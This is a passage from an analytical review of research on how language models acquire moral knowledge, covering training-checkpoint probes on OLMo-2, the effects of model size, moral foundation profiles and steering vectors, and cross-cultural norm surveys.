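These additions could teach a model moral judgments, which would undermine the claim that it absorbed them from a society's writing. Or they could only make it better at answering questions, which would raise its accuracy without adding moral knowledge. The large gap between asking a bare question and using ICM suggests that any instruction data in the small Llama and Mistral models' training was not enough to make them good at answering directly, but it does not show where their moral knowledge came from.

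Older models and models trained only on old text avoid most of these problems. GPT-3 was trained before chatbot output was common and before Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, so neither can explain its 73.3% on the commonsense task, although its training data may have included some of the Reddit posts. This score is much lower than the 86 to 96% that ICM achieved with newer and smaller models, and the available experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from better training, the method, or contaminated text.

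## When moral knowledge appears in training and what model size adds

A test of a finished model cannot show whether it learned to separate right from wrong in the first days of pretraining or near the end. Most developers publish only the finished weights, but some also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A researcher can run the same test on every checkpoint and note the first one that passes. The spacing limits how precise this date can be. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, an ability that develops at step 1,200 first shows at step 2,000. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of text.)

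The Allen Institute publishes an unusually large number of training checkpoints. There are 244 for OLMoE, a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, according to *Output Dilution* (2026). OLMo-2 1B has 37 from the first 36,000 steps alone, and these give the most detailed timing of when moral distinctions appear in training.

### Dates for four abilities

Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes on all 37 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to step 36,000. By then the model had processed about 76 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 2.2 trillion he gives for the finished version. He used four sets of sentence pairs: his pairs with morally loaded words ("betrayed" versus "greeted"), his compositional pairs, sentiment pairs ("excellent food" versus "terrible food"), and syntax pairs ("handed the finished report" versus "handed finished the report"). He placed the onset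 of each ability at the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 0.70.

| Sentence pairs | Onset | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | Step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | Step 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral pairs | Step 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | Step 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

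Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, so the probes could detect loaded words after roughly 2 billion tokens and the compositional differences after roughly 10 billion.

The onsets in the table run from moral words to sentiment, then moral context and finally grammar, which is exactly the order of the bag-of-words classifier's accuracy in the last column. A probe reaches 0.70 sooner on a dataset where individual words reveal most of the answers. Reblitz-Richardson draws the same conclusion, and treats the order as a description of how accessible the words are. The dates are therefore not evidence that OLMo-2 learned about betrayal before it learned about bad food, and a different set of grammar errors might have produced an earlier date for syntax.

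The onset steps are also less exact than they look. On the loaded words, the probes averaged 0.59 before the model was trained, probably because even random weights give different words different vectors. For the compositional pairs, the onset depended on which pairs he held out for testing. It came at step 4,000 for two random splits and at step 7,000, later than syntax, for the other two. He used only one split for each of the other datasets.

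The transfer test, in which a probe judges a kind of construction that was not in its training pairs, better shows when the compositional ability appears. Accuracy was 0.55 with random weights and 0.67 at step 2,000, above the 0.60 that a bag-of-words classifier reaches on this test. It passed 0.70 by step 3,000, reached about 0.82 by step 9,000 and was 0.83 at step 36,000. The model therefore seems to have started representing differences that depend on context, whether moral or evaluative in general, within its first 20 billion tokens.

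Reblitz-Richardson suggests that abilities based on single words appear suddenly, while those that require combining words develop gradually. His figures support this only loosely. Accuracy on loaded words rose steeply, but over several thousand steps, from 0.59 at the start to 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000. An easy dataset would also produce a steeper curve than a hard one even if the model learned both in the same way.

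He found no reliable order among the six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. For each one, the best layer reached 100% accuracy on the test sentences by step 3,000. Authority reached it first, at step 1,000, but each test had only 16 sentences, and the best layer for care misclassified only two at that step.

In his study of how models organize moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson also measured the angles between the probe directions for these six kinds at each checkpoint. The directions were nearly at right angles at the start, with an average cosine of 0.06. The average rose to 0.34 by step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to form a component that all six kinds share very early in training, then separate the kinds a little. This fits the view that general evaluation comes first, though the shared component could also reflect the tendency of moral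 sentences to be emotional.

### Measuring change after accuracy saturates

On the loaded words, the probes' average accuracy stayed at about 0.95 from step 4,000 through the remaining 32,000 steps. Because of this saturation, accuracy could not show whether the model's moral representations were still changing. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added a second measure, fragility, based on how much random noise a probe can tolerate.

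He trains a probe on a layer's hidden states as usual. He then adds random noise to the hidden states of the test sentences and increases it until the probe fails. The level at which it fails is the layer's critical noise:

σ* = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100} for which accuracy on **h** + **ε** is below 0.6

Here **h** is the hidden state, and **ε** is a vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Guessing gives 0.5, so a probe at 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. A layer with a low critical noise is fragile. If a probe never falls below 0.6, its layer gets the highest noise level on the list.

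A simplified case shows what this adds to accuracy. Suppose that every test sentence lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at the same distance d from it. The noise pushes each sentence towards the boundary or away from it by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy is then:

accuracy = Φ(d / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies this to two invented layers.

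| Noise σ | Early layer, d = 0.125 | Late layer, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Without noise, both layers have perfect accuracy. But the early layer's critical noise is 1 and the late layer's is 10, so the late layer looks ten times as robust. The distance d can be large because the two kinds of sentence differ strongly or because many of the numbers in the vector carry the same information, and critical noise does not distinguish between these causes.

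The late layer may also seem more robust simply because its vectors contain larger numbers, which has nothing to do with morality. If all the numbers are eight times as large as the early layer's, so is every distance, and the same noise is a much smaller disturbance. To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson divides each layer's hidden states by their typical size, the square root of the average squared number. If that size is 0.125 in the early layer and 1 in the late one, dividing by it makes both distances 1. Both layers then have a critical noise of 10, and the apparent difference in robustness disappears.

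Something close to this happened in OLMo-2 1B, where the typical size of the activations (the numbers in the hidden states) grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Before the correction, late layers tolerated nearly 15 times as much noise as early layers at step 10,000, and 7 times as much at step 36,000. After the correction, the ratio stayed near 2, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints robustness no longer increased steadily with depth. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the remaining factor of 2 is real, because layers also differ in how their hidden states are spread out, which affects how much the noise disturbs them.

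The correction also removes most of the change over time. The uncorrected average fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, as if moral distinctions had become much more fragile while accuracy stayed level. The corrected average rose from 13.8 to 15.0. For the compositional pairs, the uncorrected figure fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while the corrected one rose from 4.1 to 5.9. That is an increase of more than 40%, although Reblitz-Richardson calls it flat, so the representation of moral context may have become somewhat more robust after accuracy leveled off.

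This considerably weakens the claim that fragility reveals changes during pretraining that accuracy misses. Fragility is more trustworthy for comparing the same layer in models with similar activation sizes, for example after fine-tuning on different texts. Both accuracy and corrected fragility suggest that most of what a probe can detect about loaded words was present after 4,000 steps of pretraining.

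### Checkpoints of other models

Reblitz-Richardson also studied OLMo-3 7B, a larger model from the Allen Institute, over about 1.4 million steps and 10 trillion tokens. He measured fragility at only five checkpoints, roughly 353,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to show when anything happens in the first few thousand steps. Uncorrected critical noise rose from 2.9 to 5.3 between the first two checkpoints and reached 6.2 at the end, whereas in the small model it had fallen after its early peak. The two series are hard to compare because, for the 7B model, he used a shorter list of noise levels that stopped at 10 and did not average over several random draws or correct for activation size. Robustness again increased with depth, probably mostly because of activation size. Running the compositional pairs on this model, which he has not done, would help show whether their plateau at 0.77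 reflects a limit of the small model or of the probes.

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence from probes trained on 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model with 7 billion weights from the LLM360 project. The probes separated true statements from false ones, toxic statements about minorities from harmless ones, and stereotypes from their opposites. They also covered privacy and typing errors, but the study did not use a moral dataset. In every layer the paper reports, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, much as it leveled off in OLMo-2. Toxicity and stereotypes are close enough to morality that these results make an early onset of moral distinctions more plausible in other models, but they don't show when those distinctions appear.

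Qian and colleagues also looked for changes after accuracy had stopped rising. They estimated mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A layer's hidden states carried first more and then less information about the input sentence, while their information about the label (such as whether a statement was true) kept increasing. They interpret this as a short phase in which the model fits its training text, followed by a long one in which it discards irrelevant detail. Because mutual information is hard to calculate for long vectors, they used a substitute statistic, so the result suggests that learning continues but does not measure how much.

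One of their experiments does show that an early distinction can last. They computed a steering vector for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the hidden states of Amber's finished chat version. This raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, as estimated by two fine-tuned models, from 37% to 68%. A vector computed from the chat version itself raised it to 66%. So the direction for truth must have changed little enough during the second half of pretraining and the tuning that followed for the old vector to still work.

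Estimates of when specifically moral abilities appear in training still come from one model with about 1.5 billion weights, tested on English sentence pairs that one researcher assembled. His other checkpoint studies, including the one in *Output Dilution* that follows OLMoE through 11 checkpoints, use models from the same laboratory. A second group using its own sentences and a different model family could easily find that these abilities appear several thousand steps earlier or later.

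### Larger models of the same family

OLMo-2 1B already detects moral content almost perfectly, so a larger model has little room to improve on that measure. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated his analysis of the six kinds of concern on OLMo-2 7B, the directions were again distinct and shared a component of about the same size. Their average cosine was between 0.19 and 0.24 depending on the layer, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 in the 1B model. The 7B model seemed about twice as robust to noise, with an average critical noise of 10.6 compared with 5.0. Much of that difference could come from the measurement, because the figures are not corrected for activation size and the highest noise level was apparently 10 for the 1B model and 100 for the 7B model.

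Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared base models of several sizes in two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They computed a direction for each of five moral foundations from short descriptions of moral violations. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation and measured the distance between these scores and those of a comparison set about social conventions. All seven base models separated the two sets. The average distance was largest in Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.59 standard deviations, and smaller in the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, so on this measure a larger model does not represent moral content more distinctly.

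Size matters much more when a base model has to answer questions. In experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, the larger Llama 3.1 model did much better than the smaller one when asked directly about everyday moral claims. Part of this advantage came from skill at answering, since the smaller model also did well with Internal Coherence Maximization. On the utilitarianism task, however, the method only narrowed the gap from 24 percentage points to 22.

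The largest comparison by size uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, presented such dilemmas to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1 trillion weights. For each of nine features, including age, species and whether someone is crossing legally, he estimated how much the feature changes the chance of being spared. He then calculated how far a model is from people overall:

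D = √( sum over the nine features of (effect in the model − effect in people)² )

The distance from human choices shrank with the number of weights S in proportion to S^(−0.10). Multiplying the number of weights by ten thus cuts the distance by 21% on average (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). At that rate, halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large (2^10 = 1,024). Size accounted for half of the variation between models. The trend persisted when Takemoto allowed for differences between model families, and was slightly steeper, with an exponent of −0.12.

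An earlier study with fewer models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found that within the Llama family, models with 70 billion weights had distances of 0.7 to 0.8 from human judgments, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with 1 to 3 billion. There were exceptions, such as a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights that came closer to human judgments than a larger model in the same series.

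These results are better evidence about assistants than about pretraining. Takemoto chose tuned models where he could because base models often answer such prompts unreliably. He also had to use published estimates for the sizes of proprietary models. Larger models may come closer to people's preferences partly because they answer more consistently. A model that answered at random would show an effect of about zero for every feature, which would put it far from people's preferences even if it had learned them well.

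Size does not help on every test of tuned models either. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning that models write out about moral dilemmas, not their verdicts. The smallest model scored highest in three families, including Claude 4, and the mid-sized model did in two others, including Gemini 2.5. The study suggests that large models may do more of their reasoning internally. If so, the benchmark partly measures how much of its reasoning a model writes down.

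In these comparisons, the effect of model size on moral knowledge depends on the task. Small models can already detect moral content. Larger models are better at answering moral questions and, by a smaller margin, at matching people's choices in dilemmas, but performance on both tasks also depends on how well a model can follow the question.

### Separating size from the amount of text

Comparisons between finished models have another weakness, since a larger model may also have processed more text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 70% after 2 trillion tokens and a large one scores 80% after 4 trillion. If a checkpoint of the large model at 2 trillion tokens scores 79%, nearly all of the difference comes from size, whereas a score of 71% would mean that nearly all of it comes from the extra text. Takemoto's analysis did not include the amount of training text. It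 did include release dates, which made no difference, but this is a weak check because 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025.

The model suite in *Pythia* (2023) allows a cleaner comparison because it has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on identical text with the same procedure, according to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025). Comparing different sizes at the same training step therefore isolates the effect of size, while comparing checkpoints of one model isolates the effect of more text.

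The effect of model size on other abilities can vary widely by task. After 93,000 training steps, the largest Pythia model correctly predicted the last word of a passage 65% of the time and the smallest only 13%, although both had processed the same text. On a set of logic questions, the models with 70 million and 1 billion weights both scored 22%. Testing the same model sizes at the same training steps on the compositional pairs or the ETHICS scenarios would show which of these patterns moral judgment follows.

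OLMo-2 1B again provides the best evidence of how the amount of training text alone affects moral knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson reports an accuracy of 0.83 on the transfer test at step 36,000 and 0.85 for the finished model, which by his count had processed about 29 times as much text. The additional training therefore improved the detection of moral differences in context by only about two percentage points.

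In OLMo-3 7B, he also intervened on hidden states to see how strongly they affected the model's output on moral sentences. The average effect grew from almost nothing at the start of training to 7.84 halfway through, but only to 7.95 by the end. He calls this experiment exploratory because he did not check whether the effect was specific to moral sentences. Neither result measures how well the models answer moral questions at each stage, and that ability could keep improving with more text long after a probe's accuracy levels off.

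## The balance of moral foundations in training text and in models

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether base models can tell right from wrong at all. A model could do this well and still have learned much more about cruelty than about disloyalty, if disloyalty came up far less often in its training text. Researchers can use Moral Foundations Theory to describe this balance as a profile, with one score for each foundation. Psychologists often use such profiles to explain political disagreement. In US studies, liberals give most weight to care and fairness, which the theory calls the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals. Conservatives give roughly equal weight to all five foundations, including loyalty, authority and sanctity, which are called "binding" because they hold groups together.

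### Two meanings of a moral profile

A profile can describe how a model answers questions, such as the 30 items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists wrote for people. Some items ask how relevant a consideration is to a person's moral judgments, and others ask how far the person agrees with a moral statement. Researchers combine the ratings into a score for each foundation. A profile can also describe how strongly a model encodes each foundation, meaning how well researchers can tell from its hidden states that a text is about loyalty, for instance.

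These two profiles can differ because recognizing a moral concern is different from sharing it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with burning a flag still knows that other people consider it disloyal. Similarly, a model's hidden states may clearly distinguish texts about sanctity from other texts, perhaps because religious words are distinctive, even if its answers give sanctity little weight. Questionnaire answers also depend on how well a model handles rating scales and on what kind of respondent the prompt suggests.

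### Counting foundations in text

The simplest way to measure the balance of moral foundations in a text is to count words from a moral dictionary. The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, which Jeremy Frimer and colleagues compiled in 2019, lists keywords for each foundation. Counting words takes little enough compute to use on very large corpora, but it doesn't distinguish between different uses of a word. If "pure" is on the sanctity list, "pure mathematics" counts as moral language. Counting can also miss moral content that contains no keyword. "He told her husband everything" describes a betrayal but has no obvious loyalty word. A longer list also produces more matches, so raw counts for two foundations are hard to compare. Zangari and colleagues warn that word lists often miss judgments that depend on context, and that some moral concerns are easier to observe in language than others.

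A trained classifier can take context into account. Researchers have people label passages by foundation and train a model to predict the labels. One source of labels is the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which has about 61,000 posts. The classifier inherits the annotators' interpretations, and it may do worse on text that looks nothing like Reddit. Its errors also distort rare foundations more than common ones:

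observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the passages in a corpus are about care and 1% are about sanctity. A classifier that detects 80% of the relevant passages and wrongly flags 3% of the others would flag 10.7% of the corpus for care and 3.8% for sanctity. Care would seem less than three times as common as sanctity, when it is ten times as common. Nearly four in five of the passages flagged for sanctity would be errors.

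Language models can also do the labeling, but they sometimes interpret a foundation very loosely. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe sparse autoencoder features based on the web passages that activated them most, and experts in moral foundations theory checked the labels. The checked list for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B still included an "authority" feature that responds to job titles such as "assistant professor".

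Yu and colleagues examined four models using passages from 50,000 documents in FineWeb, a large web corpus. The most common confident labels were care and authority, and none was loyalty. They attribute the absence of loyalty to a shortage of suitable passages in the sample, which would fit the idea that web text contains relatively little about loyalty. But they looked only at passages that strongly activated features they had already selected, so the result does not measure how common each foundation is.

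In the main studies of moral foundation profiles in models, claims about what the training text emphasizes are inferences from the models' behavior or hidden states. These studies did not include a full audit, which would count the foundations across a model's entire pretraining corpus and correct for labeling errors.

### Questionnaire answers

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the questionnaire to Google's PaLM and four versions of GPT-3. Each prompt contained the instructions, the possible ratings, an example answer and one item. They varied the example answer, repeated each item 50 times and used the most common rating.

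These models are several generations old, and none is clearly a base model. Google had fine-tuned this version of PaLM on instructions, and Abdulhai and colleagues believed that OpenAI had trained DaVinci3 with human feedback. DaVinci2 is probably text-davinci-002, the fine-tuned model that Ramezani and Xu also used. Abdulhai and colleagues do not specify in their main text whether the two smaller models, Curie and Babbage, were base versions.

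The researchers compared the models with 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students, grouped by their stated politics. They measured the distance between a model and a group by adding the absolute differences between their scores on the five foundations.

| Model | Closest group | Distance to that group | Distance to liberals in the same sample |
|---|---|---|---|
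| DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| DaVinci2 | Anonymous conservatives | 1.23 | 4.03 |
| Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.50 | 4.70 |
| Babbage | American conservatives | 2.60 | 7.37 |
| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.90 | 2.08 |

Four of the five models were closest to a conservative group. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have a slight conservative bias, but their distance measure could produce the same result without one. For example, liberals might score 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1.5 on the five foundations while conservatives score 3 on all of them. A model that answers 3 to every item would then be 5.5 points from the liberals and match the conservatives exactly, although its answers express no moral view. DaVinci2 did distinguish between foundations, giving most weight to care and fairness and least to authority. But its scores were more even than those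 of human liberals, so part of its resemblance to conservatives could reflect weak distinctions between items.

To test how stable the scores were, the researchers placed 50 randomly chosen book dialogues before the questionnaire. PaLM's scores changed little. DaVinci2's scores for fairness and loyalty were also fairly stable, but its scores for care and authority varied more.

When prompted that it was politically conservative, DaVinci2 gave less weight to fairness and resembled human conservatives less than it did without the prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the model had absorbed a caricature of conservatism. Of the prompts they tried, "You believe that some people are more important than others" raised its sanctity score the most, though it has little to do with purity. A score on this questionnaire may therefore not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

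Newer models show the opposite pattern. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 assistants to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short vignettes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest difference was for loyalty, possibly because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train assistants to value. In one loyalty vignette, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

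The two studies' different results do not show that pretraining text became more liberal. The studies used different instruments, and companies changed both their pretraining data and their later training. Kirgis tested no base models and acknowledges that the study cannot determine which stage of training produced the differences.

### Foundation vectors in base models

Yu and colleagues' comparison of model sizes also shows how strongly seven base models encode each foundation. The researchers started with 130 published vignettes in which someone violates a foundation or an ordinary convention, the latter by refusing to replace an old rotary phone, for example. They had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, and human experts reviewed the additions. This gave them over 200 vignettes for each of the five foundations and over 200 for the conventions.

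For each foundation and each layer, they computed a vector from the hidden state **h** at the last token of every vignette:

**d** = average **h** over vignettes about the foundation − average **h** over vignettes about conventions

**v** = **d** / length of **d**

Unlike a probe, this difference of means needs no training. The researchers then scored the labeled Reddit posts with the dot product **v** · **h**, using only posts that people had confidently assigned to a single foundation. If a loyalty vector captures something about loyalty in general, posts about loyalty should score higher than posts in a comparison group, even though the vector came from vignettes.

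Their measure of separation is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within the groups. Across the 35 combinations of seven models and five foundations, separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, with the highest value for sanctity in Qwen2.5 7B. By median across the models, authority was the most strongly encoded foundation and loyalty the least.

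If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a distance d means that a randomly chosen labeled post scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The fraction of each curve's area that overlaps with the other is 2Φ(−d/2).

| Result | Distance | Chance that the labeled post scores higher | Overlap of the curves |
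|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 35 | 0.16 | 55% | 94% |
| Loyalty, median | 0.24 | 57% | 90% |
| Authority, median | 0.39 | 61% | 85% |
| Highest of the 35 | 0.71 | 69% | 72% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the lowest result is barely better than chance. Even the highest is too low for sorting individual posts reliably. The probabilities Yu and colleagues measured directly are almost the same, with medians of 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty.

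Even these figures are somewhat optimistic because of how they chose layers. For each result, they excluded layers where the labeled posts scored lower than the comparison posts, then reported the remaining layer with the largest distance. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the labeled posts scored lower in a third of the layers, on average across the foundations. They could have avoided this bias by choosing the layer on one half of the posts and measuring the distance on the other.

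The ranking of foundations may also partly reflect the tone of the vignettes. An automatic sentiment score was lowest for the authority vignettes (−0.19), near zero for the conventions, and highest for the loyalty vignettes (+0.21). If Reddit posts about moral matters tend to sound negative, a vector derived from the authority vignettes would detect them more easily than one from the loyalty vignettes. Yu and colleagues reasonably argue from the sentiment scores that a single negative tone does not explain all five vectors, but differences in tone could still affect the ranking. The median distances are therefore weak evidence that pretraining text emphasizes authority more than loyalty.

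### Steering with the foundation vectors

To test whether the models use these vectors, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden states while the models answered a newer version of the questionnaire:

**h**′ = **h** + ρ × r × **v**

Here r is the typical length of the hidden states in that layer, and ρ sets the strength, from −0.20 to 0.20. The researchers scored each answer as the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Adding the care vector should raise the care score, and subtracting it should lower the score.

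Across base and tuned models, the score changed in the expected direction and almost in proportion to ρ in 68 of the 70 combinations of foundation and model. Both exceptions involved the same tuned model. But the changes in some base models were tiny. The reported slope was 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 for Mistral 7B, so even the strongest steering moved their scores by only about 0.08 and 0.03 points, respectively.

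The straight-line response is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small enough change to a hidden state changes a model's output almost in proportion, whichever vector a researcher adds. Yu and colleagues also tried every layer and picked the one with the steepest slope in the expected direction. A random vector might pass the same test at some layer, so the result should be compared with results from random vectors tested in the same way.

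Another of their experiments is more convincing because they chose the layer using one questionnaire and measured the effect on a different one. They steered the models from authority towards care, then gave them a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. This steering should raise scores for concern about others' welfare and lower those for tradition and conformity. Five of the seven base models moved in the predicted direction on all six measures. Mistral 7B moved in the opposite direction on all six, and the base version of Qwen3 30B did so on five. Two of the measures combine others, so the six results are not independent, but in most of the base models the vectors seem to affect answers to more than one questionnaire.

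### Probes on the OLMo models

In Reblitz-Richardson's study of how models organize moral knowledge, by contrast, probes detected every foundation so well that the results gave no ranking. In every layer of OLMo-2 1B after the first, the probe for each foundation classified 15 or 16 of its 16 test sentences correctly, and in the first layer each got at least 14 right. With so few sentences, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%, so a difference of one or two sentences doesn't show that one foundation is easier to detect than another.

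The high accuracy in the first layer fits the earlier finding that single words reveal most of the answers on these sentences. The Reddit posts are harder because people wrote them for other reasons and in many styles. This probably explains much of the difference between his near-perfect accuracy and the weak separation that Yu and colleagues found.

Adding noise to the hidden states did not produce a ranking either. In the 1B model, the foundations' uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. In OLMo-2 7B, loyalty tolerated the most noise on average, although it was the weakest foundation in the models that Yu and colleagues tested. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the ranges in OLMo-2 7B also overlapped, but loyalty's low ranking has not been reproduced with a second method.

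Reblitz-Richardson also repeated part of his analysis with 30 of the published vignettes. For each foundation, he compared the direction derived from the vignettes with the one derived from his own sentences. The cosines ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions would usually have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, so the two sets capture something in common. However, the "authority direction" seems to depend mostly on which sentences were used to derive it.

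### Whether the results support moral pluralism

Yu and colleagues argue that their results support pluralist theories of morality, such as Moral Foundations Theory, over theories based on harm alone. The leading harm-based account, the theory of dyadic morality by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, holds that people's varied moral judgments largely come down to perceiving that someone has harmed someone else. On this account, a person who condemns burning a flag perceives a victim, perhaps the nation or its soldiers. Yu and colleagues reason that if a model trained only on human text separates the foundations into different directions, then morality in that text is not a single scale of harm.

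The experiments are evidence against the simplest one-dimensional view, in which moral texts differ only in how much harm they describe. If that view were right, the directions for different foundations should nearly coincide, but their average cosine in Reblitz-Richardson's study was 0.26, far below 1. In 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested, sanctity was clearly separate from the other foundations.

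But harm theorists can accept that betrayal and desecration are different subjects, because their claim is about why people condemn both. Writers use different words for treason and for incest, so a language model would represent the two differently even if every reader disapproved of both because they perceived harm. The researchers also supplied the categories. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for unrelated properties such as tense and topic had even less in common, and that is not evidence for a theory of morality.

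When an algorithm grouped moral sentences by their hidden states, without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. The best result was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. The models contain information about the foundations, but their representations of moral sentences differ mainly in other ways.

The relationships between the directions also fit Moral Foundations Theory poorly. Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, although the theory groups fairness with care. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the individualizing and binding groups, but his test could hardly have detected them. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted split had fitted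 best. Yu and colleagues caution in their appendix that these patterns are not a direct test of the theory as an account of human moral thinking.

Emotion or general disapproval could also produce the component that all the foundation directions share, so that component does not settle the question in favor of harm either. Liga and colleagues found attention heads involved in verdicts on both theft and rudeness, which likewise suggests that a model can separate moral topics and still evaluate them in much the same way.

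A fairer test would compare vignettes that people rate as equally harmful but assign to different foundations. If a model rated the sanctity violations as more wrong than the care violations, harm alone could not explain its ratings. Researchers could also derive a harm direction from sentences about injury and suffering, remove it from the model's hidden states, and measure how far the wrongness ratings for betrayal and desecration fall. If the ratings fell equally for violations of every foundation, that would favor the harm-based account of the norms in the text, though it would not show how the people who wrote the text made their judgments.

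## Which countries' norms English-trained models reflect

People almost everywhere condemn stealing, but they disagree widely about divorce, homosexuality and sex before marriage, so no single judgment on these topics can match every country's norms. Because most training text is in English, many researchers suspect that the moral judgments a model produces best match the norms of rich English-speaking countries.

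That suspicion could be about which countries' norms a model has learned or about which country's norms it defaults to. A model has learned a country's norm if naming the country in the prompt moves the model's score for an act to that country's view. It defaults to a country's norm if its score matches that country's view when the prompt names no country. The table gives invented scores for divorce, which people in country A mildly accept (+0.3) and people in country B condemn (−0.7).

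| | No country named | Country A named | Country B named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Model 2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Model 3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

Model 1 defaults to country A's norm but has also learned country B's. Model 2 also defaults to country A's norm and applies it to everyone. Model 3 has learned both norms and defaults to neither.

### The surveys and their scales

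Most studies of this question use the World Values Survey. In its seventh wave, between 2017 and 2021, interviewers in 55 countries asked people how justifiable they found 19 acts, including divorce, suicide, tax cheating and political violence. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A country's rating for an act is again the average of these answers on a scale from −1 to 1. To convert an answer x to that scale, researchers can use:

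scaled rating = 2 × (x − 1) / 9 − 1

An answer of 1 becomes −1 and the midpoint of 5.5 becomes 0.

The second common source is a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, which covered about 40 countries and eight topics, such as gambling, contraception and drinking alcohol. People could call each morally acceptable (+1), morally unacceptable (−1) or not a moral issue (0). A country's rating on a topic is therefore the share who accept it minus the share who reject it.

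In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) calculated how much countries' ratings differ. In the World Values Survey, the standard deviation between countries is about 0.47 for sex before marriage and 0.46 for homosexuality, but only 0.12 for stealing and for violence against other people.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Ramezani and Xu tested whether English-language models capture these differences by naming a country at the start of each prompt, as in "In [country] getting a divorce is …". They scored each prompt with their five pairs of judgment words. The scores' correlations with the surveys were well below the 0.85 that text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 they used, had reached on the Darmstadt group's widely shared norms.

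| Model | World Values Survey, no country | World Values Survey, country named | Pew, no country | Pew, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| text-davinci-002, word probabilities | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| text-davinci-002, multiple choice | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Since OpenAI had already tuned text-davinci-002, the evidence about base models comes mainly from GPT-2. Naming the country in the prompt did not help GPT-2 Large on the World Values Survey. It helped considerably on the Pew survey, but the correlation was only 0.19 with the template "People in [country] believe …". Text-davinci-002 may also have had an advantage on Pew because it could reproduce sentences from the survey's website, but the ratings it generated differed from the real ones, so it had not simply memorized the results.

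Even a high correlation in this test would be weak evidence that a model has learned how countries differ. The comparison pools all topics and countries, so a model can do well just by ranking the topics correctly. In the invented example below, the model gives each act the same score in both countries.

| Act | People in country A | People in country B | Model, either country |
|---|---|---|---|
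| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Divorce | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Casual sex | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

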